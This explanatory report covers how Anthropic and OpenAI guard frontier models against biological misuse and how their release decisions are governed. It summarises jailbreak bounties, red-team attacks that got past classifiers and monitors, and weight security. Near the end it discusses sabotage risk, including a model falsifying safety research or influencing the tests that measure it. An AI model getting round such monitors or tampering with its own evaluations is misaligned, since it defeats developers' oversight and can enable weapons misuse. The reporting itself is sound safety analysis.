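Sharma and colleagues give simplified examples for chemical weapons. The allowed list includes naming common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, while the forbidden list includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The allowed list is as necessary as the forbidden one, because a classifier trained only on dangerous examples might learn to block anything that mentions chemistry.

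The researchers then used a language model without refusal training to write questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and reworded these examples, added known types of jailbreak, and used a model to generate new attacks. To teach the classifiers not to flag most conversations, they also included a large collection of ordinary, harmless text, which came from contractors and contained no customer conversations.

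This method lets a company respond to a new threat by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining, without collecting real examples of people seeking weapons. But the classifiers depend on the list, so they may miss a dangerous activity that nobody thought to include.

At launch, the classifiers for Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic was considering extending the classifiers to some of these. Meanwhile, it relied on its baseline protections for all three, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests.

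### Attempts to break Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma and colleagues first tested an early version by inviting 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to a bounty program with prizes of up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten dangerous questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model, and nobody got more than six with a similar level of detail. However, this version refused far more harmless requests than later ones, so it was not yet practical to sell.

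Anthropic followed this with a public challenge that used eight questions about chemical weapons. On the first question, 339 people got past the classifiers, but only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and they averaged 50 hours. In a later summary of its first-generation classifiers, Anthropic counts one universal jailbreak from a bounty program. If that refers to the same challenge, most of the four probably had no single strategy that worked on every question.

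Even people who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. The challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader told participants whether their answers were good enough. Nobody got through the sixth question with fewer than 40 rounds of this feedback. A novice attacker would have no grader and might not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

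The successful answers also contained less detail than an unguarded model's. Averaged over the eight questions, they earned about 69% of the unguarded model's score. Anthropic describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher, but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly better, at 4.8 against 4.4. Participants had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed, so they could probably have obtained more detail than they did.

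Anthropic acknowledges limits on how far these results apply to Opus 4. It tested earlier classifiers than the ones it deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer harmless requests, so they could be easier to get past. The challenge used chemical questions, while the deployed classifiers covered biology, and some questions are harder to protect than others. Few participants had experience with this type of defense, and attackers could be expected to improve with practice.

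Anthropic also ran automated tests on the classifiers it was about to release. It applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions to produce about 10,000 test cases, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from the earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the older system. The new classifiers, which were smaller, were therefore at least as good as the older system against known attacks. Their performance against new attacks was less certain, and participants in the bounty on the newer classifiers had already found a few jailbreaks that might be effective. Anthropic said it had fixes for all of them.

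A separate trial tested whether a successful jailbreak would help a novice. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology into three equal groups and gave them up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Within the trial's precision, the third group did no better than the internet group. The unguarded-model group did significantly better than both.

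This supports Anthropic's view that getting past the classifiers can damage a model's answers so much that they are of little use. But eight people per group is too few to rule out a modest benefit, and Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might not do the same damage.

### OpenAI's protections for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI sorted biological content into three classes. Weaponization is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate purpose. High-risk dual-use biology is help that could substantially advance either a vaccine or a weapon, such as detailed assistance with modifying a virus. Low-risk content is general explanation that would not enable anyone to do laboratory work.

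OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help with dual-use topics. This broad restriction affects many legitimate biologists, and OpenAI was building a trusted access program to give vetted customers detailed dual-use answers while still blocking weaponization. The restriction is broad partly because outside experts had persuaded OpenAI to guard against skilled attackers as well as the novices its High threshold concerns.

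OpenAI tested this training on difficult prompts written by red-teamers with biosafety-related PhDs. ChatGPT agent responded safely to 87.9% of them, compared with 77.9% for the earlier o4-mini, which OpenAI did not treat as High. Because the training did not prevent every unsafe response, OpenAI did not rely on refusals alone.

A two-stage monitor checks all ChatGPT agent traffic, including users' messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers. A fast classifier first picks out anything related to biology. A slower reasoning model then decides which of OpenAI's classes that content belongs to and whether the user may see it, so only a small part of the traffic goes through the slower check.

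| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Recall is the share of relevant cases that a stage catches, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are relevant. The reasoning monitor missed about one dangerous example in six, and about a third of the examples it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI chose to favor recall, even though this meant blocking some safe requests.

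Multiplying the two recall figures suggests that the monitor as a whole would catch about 80% of dangerous content. This is probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on cases chosen for their difficulty, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. However, a determined attacker would also look for difficult cases.

OpenAI's other main protection is to ban people who keep trying to get help with weapons. Automated systems and human reviewers, including biological threat experts, look for these users. OpenAI can close their accounts, try to stop them from returning under new names and, in extreme cases, notify the police. OpenAI tested its review process with two days of red-teaming traffic, and its staff identified and banned every active red-teamer. The threat of a ban makes jailbreaks harder to develop because most attempts fail,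 and each failure can draw attention to the account.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 with the same monitor, which OpenAI did not test again. The main change was that OpenAI, for the first time, let outside developers use its programming interface (API) to build products on a model it treated as High in biology. A developer's product may have thousands of users whom OpenAI cannot identify, so OpenAI introduced a label that developers can attach to each user's requests. OpenAI would recommend the label if it saw repeated dangerous requests, and it could cut off developers who declined to use it.

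### What OpenAI's outside testers found

OpenAI gave several groups access to the two models before or around their release. The groups included FAR.AI, a safety research organization; Gray Swan, which runs red-teaming competitions; and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

| Testers | Model | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 red-teamers with biosafety-related PhDs | ChatGPT agent | 179 submissions | 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed these or judged the content allowable |
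| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AISI | Early versions of ChatGPT agent's safeguards | Four rounds of testing and fixes | Seven universal attacks, all since patched |
| 19 red-teamers with biology PhDs | GPT-5, through the API | About 380 hours | 46 reports, three with specific and practically useful content |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5, through the API | 80 hours | Several partial vulnerabilities, and one possible complete bypass with much poorer answers |
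| Gray Swan participants | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 jailbreak reports, or 0.98% of attempts |
| UK AISI | GPT-5 | Ongoing collaboration | Several attacks past the model's refusals, one of them past every layer |

Many of the successful attacks on GPT-5 got past only the model's refusal training. OpenAI concluded that its monitor would have blocked the three useful reports from the biology PhDs. It also reviewed 60 examples from the Gray Swan competition and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors. The safeguards therefore depended heavily on the monitor. After testing ChatGPT agent, FAR.AI had warned that such reliance on monitoring could be a single point of failure, although it found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

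UK AISI's attack on every layer of GPT-5's defenses is the most serious result in the table, and OpenAI was still working on a fix when it published the model's system card. UK AISI had advantages that an ordinary attacker would lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists access to unreleased versions of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the monitor's private reasoning. OpenAI had also turned off account bans for the testers.

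UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025. In its view, the collaboration substantially strengthened the safeguards. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack needed sophisticated techniques and would set off many warnings, which would probably lead to a ban. The protection therefore depends on OpenAI acting on those warnings before the attacker finishes.

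OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards in place, would help people with backgrounds in other sciences answer questions about creating biological threats. Participants took one 60-minute quiz with the agent and another with only search engines and other ordinary resources. Average scores were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it on questions about one threat, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on questions about another.

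OpenAI designed this study to detect only a large effect, and the results are good evidence against one. They do not rule out a smaller benefit, particularly on the first set of questions. An hour-long quiz is also a poor test of the weeks or months of persistent use that OpenAI considered the main danger.

In September 2025, after GPT-5's release, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single jailbreak prompt that could get the model to answer ten biological and chemical questions without setting off the moderation system. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts.

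### Protecting the model weights

These filters would not stop someone who stole the model's weights and ran a private copy. For Opus 4, the ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal the weights, and the company introduced more than 100 new security controls.

The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the computing systems that store the model weights. Because the weights are large, a thief who has already broken in would need a long time to copy them. Anthropic discloses neither the size of the files nor the limit, but at one megabyte per second, for example, a terabyte of data would take more than 11 days to leave. In that time, security staff might notice the unusual traffic and stop it. The limits were preliminary in May 2025. Anthropic expected to make undetected theft very difficult "over time", and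 did not say it had done so.

A second control prevents any employee from accessing the weights alone. Anyone who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one employee's account would still need someone else to approve the request. Other controls allow only approved software on company computers and require extra review of some changes to sensitive code. Anthropic also requires equivalent security from the outside companies that host its models.

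The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. It does not cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase such groups' ability to do harm. This is plausible for a state that already has weapons experts, but a state could pass the weights to others or lose control of them. Anthropic judged it unlikely that stolen weights would become widely available.

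The standard also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy defines as people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. These employees are best placed to steal the weights. The approval rule makes such a theft harder, but Anthropic did not promise to be secure against it.

Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security. When it activated ASL-3, the figure was 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent" roles.

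OpenAI disclosed much less about its security than Anthropic did. For ChatGPT agent, it listed access control, strengthened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, and monitoring, along with teams for intrusion detection and insider risk. It repeated almost the same paragraph for GPT-5. OpenAI did not specify in either system card which attackers it could withstand or how many controls it had added, so outsiders cannot compare the two companies' security.

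### What the safeguards cost

The first published figures are for the improved classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built after the invited red-teaming. These classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and caused it to refuse an additional 0.38% of requests on Anthropic's consumer service. Anthropic reduced wrongful blocks further before it released Opus 4 and described the extra computation as moderate, but it gave no new figures for either.

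Averages like these understate the burden on biologists, because most people never ask a chatbot about viruses and the wrongful blocks fall mainly on the few who do. When Anthropic tested its method for rapid fixes, the classifier blocked 21.5% of harmless graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. A fix that makes the model safer can thus make it less useful to scientists, although Anthropic thought that adding more examples of harmless advanced biology to the training data would help.

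*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs much less computation. Its first stage checks every exchange with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal signals that the main model already produces while it writes. The probe adds very little computation. Only suspicious exchanges go to the second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a warning there leads to a closer check rather than a refusal.

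In a trial on real traffic, the complete system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It cost less than a fortieth as much to run as an intermediate design, which had cost about 50% more than the original type of classifier. The complete system therefore cost about 1/27 as much to run as the original.

The trade-off remained even as classifiers became cheaper, because Anthropic's models also became more capable. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. It expected many false positives that would frustrate legitimate users, but thought misuse could be catastrophic. Blocking the whole subject at least let it offer the model to everyone else.

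That is a much heavier burden than the narrow filter on Opus 4 imposed. Automatic switching to another model also applies to the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic was still considering how to open access for dual-use biology research.

### How well the safeguards hold

UK AISI has tested the safeguards of several leading companies and found universal jailbreaks in every system. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, these jailbreaks produce forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

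Jailbreaking leading systems now takes considerably more work, though. UK AISI compared two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse to the earlier system, while experts working on the later one spent more than seven hours developing a new jailbreak, about 40 times as long. UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

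Seven hours is still much less than the 33 hours that the fastest successful participant needed in Anthropic's public challenge. The testers, systems and criteria for success were different, so the two figures do not conflict, but neither can be treated as the time it takes to break a company's safeguards.

UK AISI also found that protection varied widely. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and even well-defended systems were often much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biological misuse. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Protection depended most on how much effort a company had put into its defenses, so a strong result for one company's biological safeguards is little evidence about another company's safeguards, or about the same company's safeguards in a different area.

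Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets a model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to a system of the original type, which guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Anthropic had also used Sonnet 3.7 to test its ASL-3 classifiers before launch, so these figures are probably a better guide to Opus 4's original protections than the results of the public challenge.

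The intermediate design, which judged each answer together with the question that prompted it, had two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. That is about half the earlier rate, but with so few cases, a result at least this favorable to the newer design would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two systems were equally easy to break. One jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find, got the intermediate design to answer all eight questions.

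Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours testing the final system, which uses less compute, without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. This is the best result Anthropic has published for its classifiers, but an earlier two-stage version had also passed this test in the bounty program. Experts outside the program then found universal jailbreaks for that earlier version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final system may have similar weaknesses that bounty participants did not find.

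The safeguards now have to cover more capable models and more everyday products. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the API's biological filters turned off. The model outscored all the human experts on SecureBio's written tests, though the results on longer tasks were less conclusive. OpenAI later treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in both biology and cybersecurity, which it had not done for any earlier Instant model.

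Models with published weights also limit what any company's safeguards can achieve, because the developer cannot patch copies that other people already have. UK AISI adds that the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so dangerous abilities that only a few companies offer at first will later be available from many sources. In its view, strong safeguards on the leading models can delay this and give governments and biosecurity organizations time to prepare.

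## Who decides that the safeguards are sufficient

No safeguard that Anthropic or OpenAI added in 2025 was certain to stop a determined attacker, so each company had to decide how much protection was enough for a release. The chief executive and one other official made that decision at Anthropic, while the chief executive or a delegate made it at OpenAI. Outside experts tested the safeguards and gave advice, but neither company's policy let them stop a launch.

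### Standards without a number

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to make its safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. The policy listed seven criteria: threat modeling, layered defenses, red-teaming, quick repair of weaknesses, monitoring, controls on trusted users, and equivalent protection on partner companies' systems. The red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic did not set a required number of testing hours or a pass mark, reasoning that a sensible pass mark would depend on other defenses, such as how quickly it could respond to a jailbreak.

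OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not state how unlikely such harm must be. OpenAI's staff are supposed to choose a measure of effectiveness and a minimum result for each safeguard. The framework gives examples of measures but no minimum results.

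OpenAI's 2023 framework had a more mechanical rule. The company reran its capability tests with safeguards in place, and the score determined whether it could release the model. OpenAI now calls this approach "flawed". A model trained to refuse dangerous questions would probably score low on such tests even if a simple jailbreak restored its abilities. OpenAI therefore had good reason to drop the rule, but the decision now depends on judgement instead of a required score.

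Zach Stein-Perlman, who reviews AI companies' safety practices on his blog AI Lab Watch, thought OpenAI's 2025 framework was clearly better than the old one. But he objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the new framework's sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

### How Anthropic read its standard

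In its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that its standard had several reasonable interpretations. It chose a largely qualitative test, which required the company to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals obtain and use CBRN weapons, and then put "significant obstacles" in the way.

Anthropic did not set a number because nobody had established empirically that AI could help individuals build such weapons. Without reliable real-world statistics, it could not calculate the probability of a catastrophe with any confidence.

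Anthropic also appealed to the standard's original purpose. When the company wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. Anthropic understood the standard as a commitment to end that situation, and believed it had done so. Its red-teaming results support the claim that jailbreaks had become harder to find, but they do not show how hard finding one needed to be.

Anthropic considered two stricter readings of its policy. One would have required it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, and the other would have required safeguards that were 100% effective against the threats it had identified. It rejected both because the policy did not explicitly require either, and because the requirements for monitoring and quick repair implied that some attacks might succeed. It also argued that the burdens of extreme precautions could outweigh their benefits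 and take resources from its other work to reduce risk.

These are good arguments against demanding perfection, but they do not rule out a standard between significant obstacles and perfect safeguards. For example, Anthropic could have set a maximum time for a public jailbreak to remain usable. It predicted how often such jailbreaks would be available but did not set a limit.

The chosen reading of the standard also determined which weaknesses Anthropic could accept. The company thought attacks were less likely if they needed only brief help or used weapons it had not focused on, so it concluded that the standard did not require strong assurance against them. It "provisionally excluded" attacks that did not involve weeks or months of sustained use of the model from its main analysis, though it thought the safeguards would reduce those risks too.

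For attackers who did need sustained help, Anthropic was most concerned about a publicly known universal jailbreak. It also considered six other routes:

- finding a private jailbreak
- buying one
- exploiting a trusted customer's exemption
- stealing the model weights
- using a copy of the model that someone else had stolen
- asking harmless-looking questions that together gave dangerous help

Anthropic judged each of these routes unlikely. To buy a useful jailbreak, for instance, an attacker would need a seller who had found it well before the bounty hunters did and sold it only to people who kept it secret. That judgment is plausible for each route separately, but the published report does not estimate their combined risk. If six independent routes each had a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 26%.

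Anthropic committed to reviewing its conclusion at least once a year. If it learned of an important change, such as evidence that attackers needed less time with the model than it had assumed, its Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and act within 30 days. The company published a list of developments it would monitor but did not specify how bad any of them would have to become before it considered the safeguards inadequate.

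### Decisions inside the companies

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic first writes a Safeguards Report arguing that it has met the standard and recommending whether to deploy the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee designated to oversee the policy, receive the report and make the final decision. They also seek comments from experts inside and outside the company, usually to improve future assessments. In high-stakes cases, they would "likely" seek those comments before deciding.

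Before going ahead, they share the decision, the report and the comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy. Both can therefore object before the release, but version 2.2 does not require either to approve it.

Where the policy's wording is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive. The two people who decided whether the safeguards met the standard therefore also had authority to interpret it. Employees can report suspected violations to the officer anonymously, and the policy provides a way to take complaints about the officer to board members.

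OpenAI's staff compile a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the report. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions. The group also considers the risk that other developers' models already pose.

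OpenAI's "leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions within the group. Leadership can reject the group's advice or act without it, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster".

The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, reverse leadership's decisions or order a different course of action. However, the framework does not require the committee to approve each release, and guarantees it only "visibility into processes" unless it asks for more. The committee can therefore stop a launch only if it learns of a problem in time.

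Google DeepMind also reviewed the risk internally, through its Responsibility and Safety Council. In all three cases, the people who accepted the risk worked for the company that stood to gain from the release.

Anthropic gave its board and the Trust a larger role in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, both must approve the company's Risk Report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. This is the argument that a model adds little to the danger other developers already create. Requiring more approval in this case is sensible because a company under competitive pressure could easily use that argument to excuse weak safeguards.

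### Outside testers and published reports

Outsiders had very different levels of access to the safeguards in 2025. None of them had a formal veto.

| Outside party | What it could see | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, working with OpenAI | Unreleased safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the monitor's private reasoning | Could report weaknesses but not require OpenAI to fix them before launch |
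| Testers such as FAR.AI | The systems that developers asked them to attack | Worked for a limited time |
| Anthropic's annual compliance reviewer | Whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy | Did not judge whether the outcome was safe |
| US government, under Anthropic's policy | Notice that a model needed more than ASL-2 protection | Notice did not give it a right of approval |
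| The public | System cards and Anthropic's redacted safeguards report | Could not examine the confidential evidence |

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it was still working on a fix for UK AISI's attack on every layer of the model's defenses. This does not prove that the launch was reckless, since the testers had unusual access. But that access gave them no authority over the release, and OpenAI alone decided how much weight to give the finding.

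OpenAI also decides whether outsiders test its safeguards. Under its framework, it arranges these tests if it thinks a release warrants them and good testers are available. The Safety Advisory Group may ask for an independent opinion on the evidence, but does not have to.

Anthropic also took outside advice earlier, when Deloitte, SecureBio and an expert workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum helped it work out how an attack would unfold. This advice mattered because Anthropic's case for the safeguards depends heavily on the assumption that attackers need help for weeks or months. The public cannot examine the full reasoning because Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models and its documentation of how it meets the standard on partners' systems, which together cover two of the seven criteria.

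Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of the most likely routes to a biological weapon could help someone build one. A qualified reviewer with confidential access could check the reasoning without that risk.

The annual compliance review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures. It was not designed to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and Anthropic could pass it even if they were too weak. In its own review in 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

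According to GovAI, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required independent review of a Risk Report only if the model was "highly capable" and the report was significantly redacted. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic ties "highly capable" to models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly caused by automated research. Many models could be dangerous without meeting either criterion.

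Anthropic partly closed the gap in April 2026, when it authorized the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's case about misaligned models. Claude may find errors in that case, but its review is not independent, because Anthropic made Claude.

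In the July version of its policy, Anthropic argues that developers should write the case for safety but third parties should ultimately decide whether it is adequate. It suggests doing this through government regulation, and possibly through voluntary arrangements with auditors or standards bodies in the meantime. OpenAI has been less specific, saying in August 2026 that it intended to involve external organizations as it revised its approach.

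### The criticism of ChatGPT agent's safeguards

In *ChatGPT Agent*, written soon after the July 2025 launch, Stein-Perlman assessed OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI's case for release rested on the safeguards, and he thought its weakest assumption was that users could not persistently jailbreak the system. OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities that testers found, so the test results no longer showed how hard it was to attack the released product. UK AISI later judged that new universal attacks required sophisticated techniques, which is some evidence that the fixes had worked.

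He also doubted that bans would stop attackers, who could use several accounts. OpenAI's framework suggests measuring how many accounts red-teamers can create without detection, and how well identity checks prevent banned users from returning. The test that OpenAI described for ChatGPT agent, in which staff caught every active red-teamer, did not measure either of these.

Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI had not made clear whether it claimed to meet its own High security standard. The system card referred to safeguards "consistent with High capability models" without specifying whether these included security controls. He added that even a direct claim would be almost impossible for outsiders to disprove, because the standard is so vague. OpenAI's framework lists practices such as restricted access, continuous monitoring and independent audits, but does not specify which attackers they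 must be able to stop.

His other main concern was misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI's framework calls for a separate report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category. But this requirement appears under the heading of long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, so it is unclear whether a High designation in biology is enough or whether the model must also have this autonomy. Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI had published nothing on misalignment safeguards for ChatGPT agent and did not appear to measure autonomy. The 2026 complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex involved a similar ambiguity.

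Despite these objections, he thought OpenAI's work on the launch was about as good as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and better than any other AI company's. He was less worried about customers misusing a model than about stolen weights or misaligned models, the dangers OpenAI had disclosed least about.

### Legal duties to follow a published framework

Companies originally adopted these policies voluntarily, and there was no specific penalty for breaking them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

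The law does not set an acceptable level of risk or require a state official to approve each model. Developers still choose most of what their frameworks promise, so their legal duties are vague if those promises are vague.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories commit to adopting a safety framework and deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable before they proceed.

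In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of requirements. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses, a much lower bar for harm than in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that conclusion might no longer hold. If the risks exceed acceptable levels, it may not deploy the model without further safeguards. The document does not give a maximum probability of harm.

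When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law. The new document closely follows the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical in biology and cybersecurity, but omits its explicit rule about halting development at Critical. Since OpenAI identifies the new document as its framework under SB 53, the state might find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

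Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's specific requirements in other documents. Its legal duties therefore depend partly on which of its voluntary commitments it repeats in those documents.

To comply with the EU code, OpenAI promises to write and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed its framework. Such a failure is easiest to identify when the company has missed a specific step, such as reviewing the framework annually or publishing a material change within 30 days. A regulator would find it harder to prove that OpenAI had accepted too much risk, because it would first have to establish how much risk the framework allowed.

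## Automated AI research: a threshold that could not be cleanly ruled out

While the biological thresholds concern people who misuse a model, Anthropic's thresholds for AI research and development (R&D) address two other dangers. A model that does much of the work of AI research could speed up progress so much that companies can no longer assess the risks in time. A model that works for long periods without supervision could also do serious harm by itself if it pursued goals its developers did not intend.

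By February 2026, Anthropic's automated tests could no longer show that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the first of these thresholds, AI R&D-4. The company concluded that the model was below the threshold mainly from a survey of 16 employees.

### What AI R&D-4 required

A model reaches the AI R&D-4 threshold if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic considers this a very high bar. A model that can do most of a junior researcher's short tasks does not meet it unless it can also manage long projects reliably.

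At this threshold, the Responsible Scaling Policy required the ASL-3 security standard and an "affirmative case", a written argument in which Anthropic identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how it has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic already applied the ASL-3 standard to its leading models, so declaring a crossing would have added only the requirement to write the affirmative case.

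The next threshold, AI R&D-5, is a dramatic acceleration in how fast AI systems improve. It requires at least ASL-4 security, which should protect a model's weights from state-level attackers. Anthropic expected to need much stronger safeguards at that point but had not worked them out in detail.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) practiced writing such a case for Claude Opus 4, which it had judged to be below AI R&D-4. The pilot report covered sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organization's systems to tamper with those systems or the organization's decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might falsify the results of safety research.

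Anthropic argued that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not completely negligible, though its staff could not agree on a probability. Anthropic said in its announcement that it chose the name "risk report" because it was describing the existing risk, not claiming to have met a level set in advance.

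METR (2025) reviewed the pilot and thought some of its conclusions might be overconfident. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely and did not think it created a significant risk of sabotage.

Anthropic finished the pilot in October 2025, by which time it had released two newer models that the report did not cover. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report that met the AI R&D-4 standard for every future frontier model that was more capable. Its compliance with the policy would then no longer depend on a difficult, subjective judgement of what each model could do.

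### The tests that Opus 4.6 outgrew

Opus 4.6 was the first model this promise covered. Its results on some of Anthropic's main research and engineering tests were as follows.

| Task | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel, a small program for heavy calculations | 100× | 427× with an experimental setup, 190× with the standard one |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
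| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests | 65.83% |
| Complete scaled-down AI research projects | Below 0.6 rules the capability out | 0.6124 |
| Fix real software problems that take more than an hour | 22.5 of 45 | 21.24 of 45 |

The kernel result attracted the most attention. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about eight hours to reach a 200× speed-up and 40 hours to reach 300×. The model's best attempt fell just short of 200× with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work, but went well past 300× with an experimental one. Anthropic concluded that its standard scaffold was limiting the model's performance. A better scaffold could therefore move a model closer to the threshold after its release.

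Anthropic's summary of the first set of research tasks lists forecasting as the only one where the model fell short, but the detailed results show that the model also missed the threshold on the complex compiler tests. The model scored slightly below the pass mark on ordinary software problems too, a test that Anthropic uses for an earlier checkpoint than AI R&D-4. Because a model can narrowly fail a test for the lower level while passing most of those for the higher one, the scores do not show how far it is from either level.

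These tests were designed to rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, so passing them did not prove that it could. Anthropic announced that it would stop using the first set of research tasks.

Another problem with the testing was that Anthropic's staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the evaluation software and analyze the results. Anthropic did not think this had created a significant risk, but it acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tests meant to measure it.

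### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. None of them said it did, according to the model's system card.

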